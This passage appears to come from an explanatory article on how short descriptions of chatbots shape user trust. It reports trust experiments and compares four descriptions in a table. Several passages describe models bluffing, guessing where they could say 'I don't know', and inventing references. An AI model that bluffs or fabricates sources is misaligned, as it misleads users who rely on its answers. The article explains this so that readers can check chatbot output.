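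Chen and colleagues had written contradictions into half of the chatbot's answers. The machine video had one specific effect, which was to make people less likely to agree with these answers. People who had seen it agreed with 57 percent of them, compared with 62 percent across all groups. In this experiment, contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones, so rejecting them didn't in itself improve anyone's score. In ordinary use it might, because all the contradictions that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found in their chatbot's unaltered explanations were in wrong answers.

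These experiments suggest that changing a few words has a modest effect on trust, which may not be the effect people expect. But they tested only brief exposure to a description, and years of hearing that AI is a friend or a fraud could have a larger effect.

### Choosing a short description

People will keep using short descriptions of chatbots, and every short description leaves something out. The best description for a user is the one whose inaccuracies cause the least harm.

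| Description | What it explains | Mistakes it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Why text can be fluent and false | Expecting failure on hard tasks; overlooking search, tools and later training |
| Simulator of discourse | Why a model can write in the style of an expert without being one | Treating correct work as mere imitation |
| Exam-taker | Why a model guesses when it could say "I don't know" | Assuming that high test scores carry over to other work; assuming that it always bluffs |
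| Capable assistant whose work needs checking | Why people use these systems, and why they have to be careful | Expecting human judgement and responsibility; checking everything or, after a while, nothing |

A programmer who thinks of a model as "autocomplete" may not ask it for help with a difficult bug, and a manager may underestimate what an employee could do with it.

"Simulator of discourse" comes from Lin, who calls language models simulators "of discourse and task performance". Unlike a simulated storm, a simulated calculation that gives the right answer is the real thing. Someone who hears the phrase without "task performance" could conclude that a model's proof is only an imitation of a proof, even after a program has checked it. The phrase is also too technical for most people.

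"Exam-taker" fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess, and it is easy to understand because most people have bluffed in an exam. It also helps readers ask whether the model could have learned the answer or is guessing. It works less well for a system that searches the web and runs programs, since an exam-taker usually has to work from memory.

"Capable assistant whose work needs checking" is the best of the four descriptions for everyday use because it is the only one that includes advice for the user. It fits both excellent work and serious mistakes, and it remains useful as models improve, although users will need to check less.

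The weakness of this description is the word "assistant". A good human assistant usually knows when to ask for help, is about equally good at similar tasks, and may be fired for inventing a reference. A user who expects the same of a chatbot will check too little. None of these experiments tested this description, and people may learn to ignore "needs checking" as they ignore other standard warnings. A warning to check the names, dates, figures, quotations and references that a decision depends on would be more specific, and so harder to ignore and quicker to follow.
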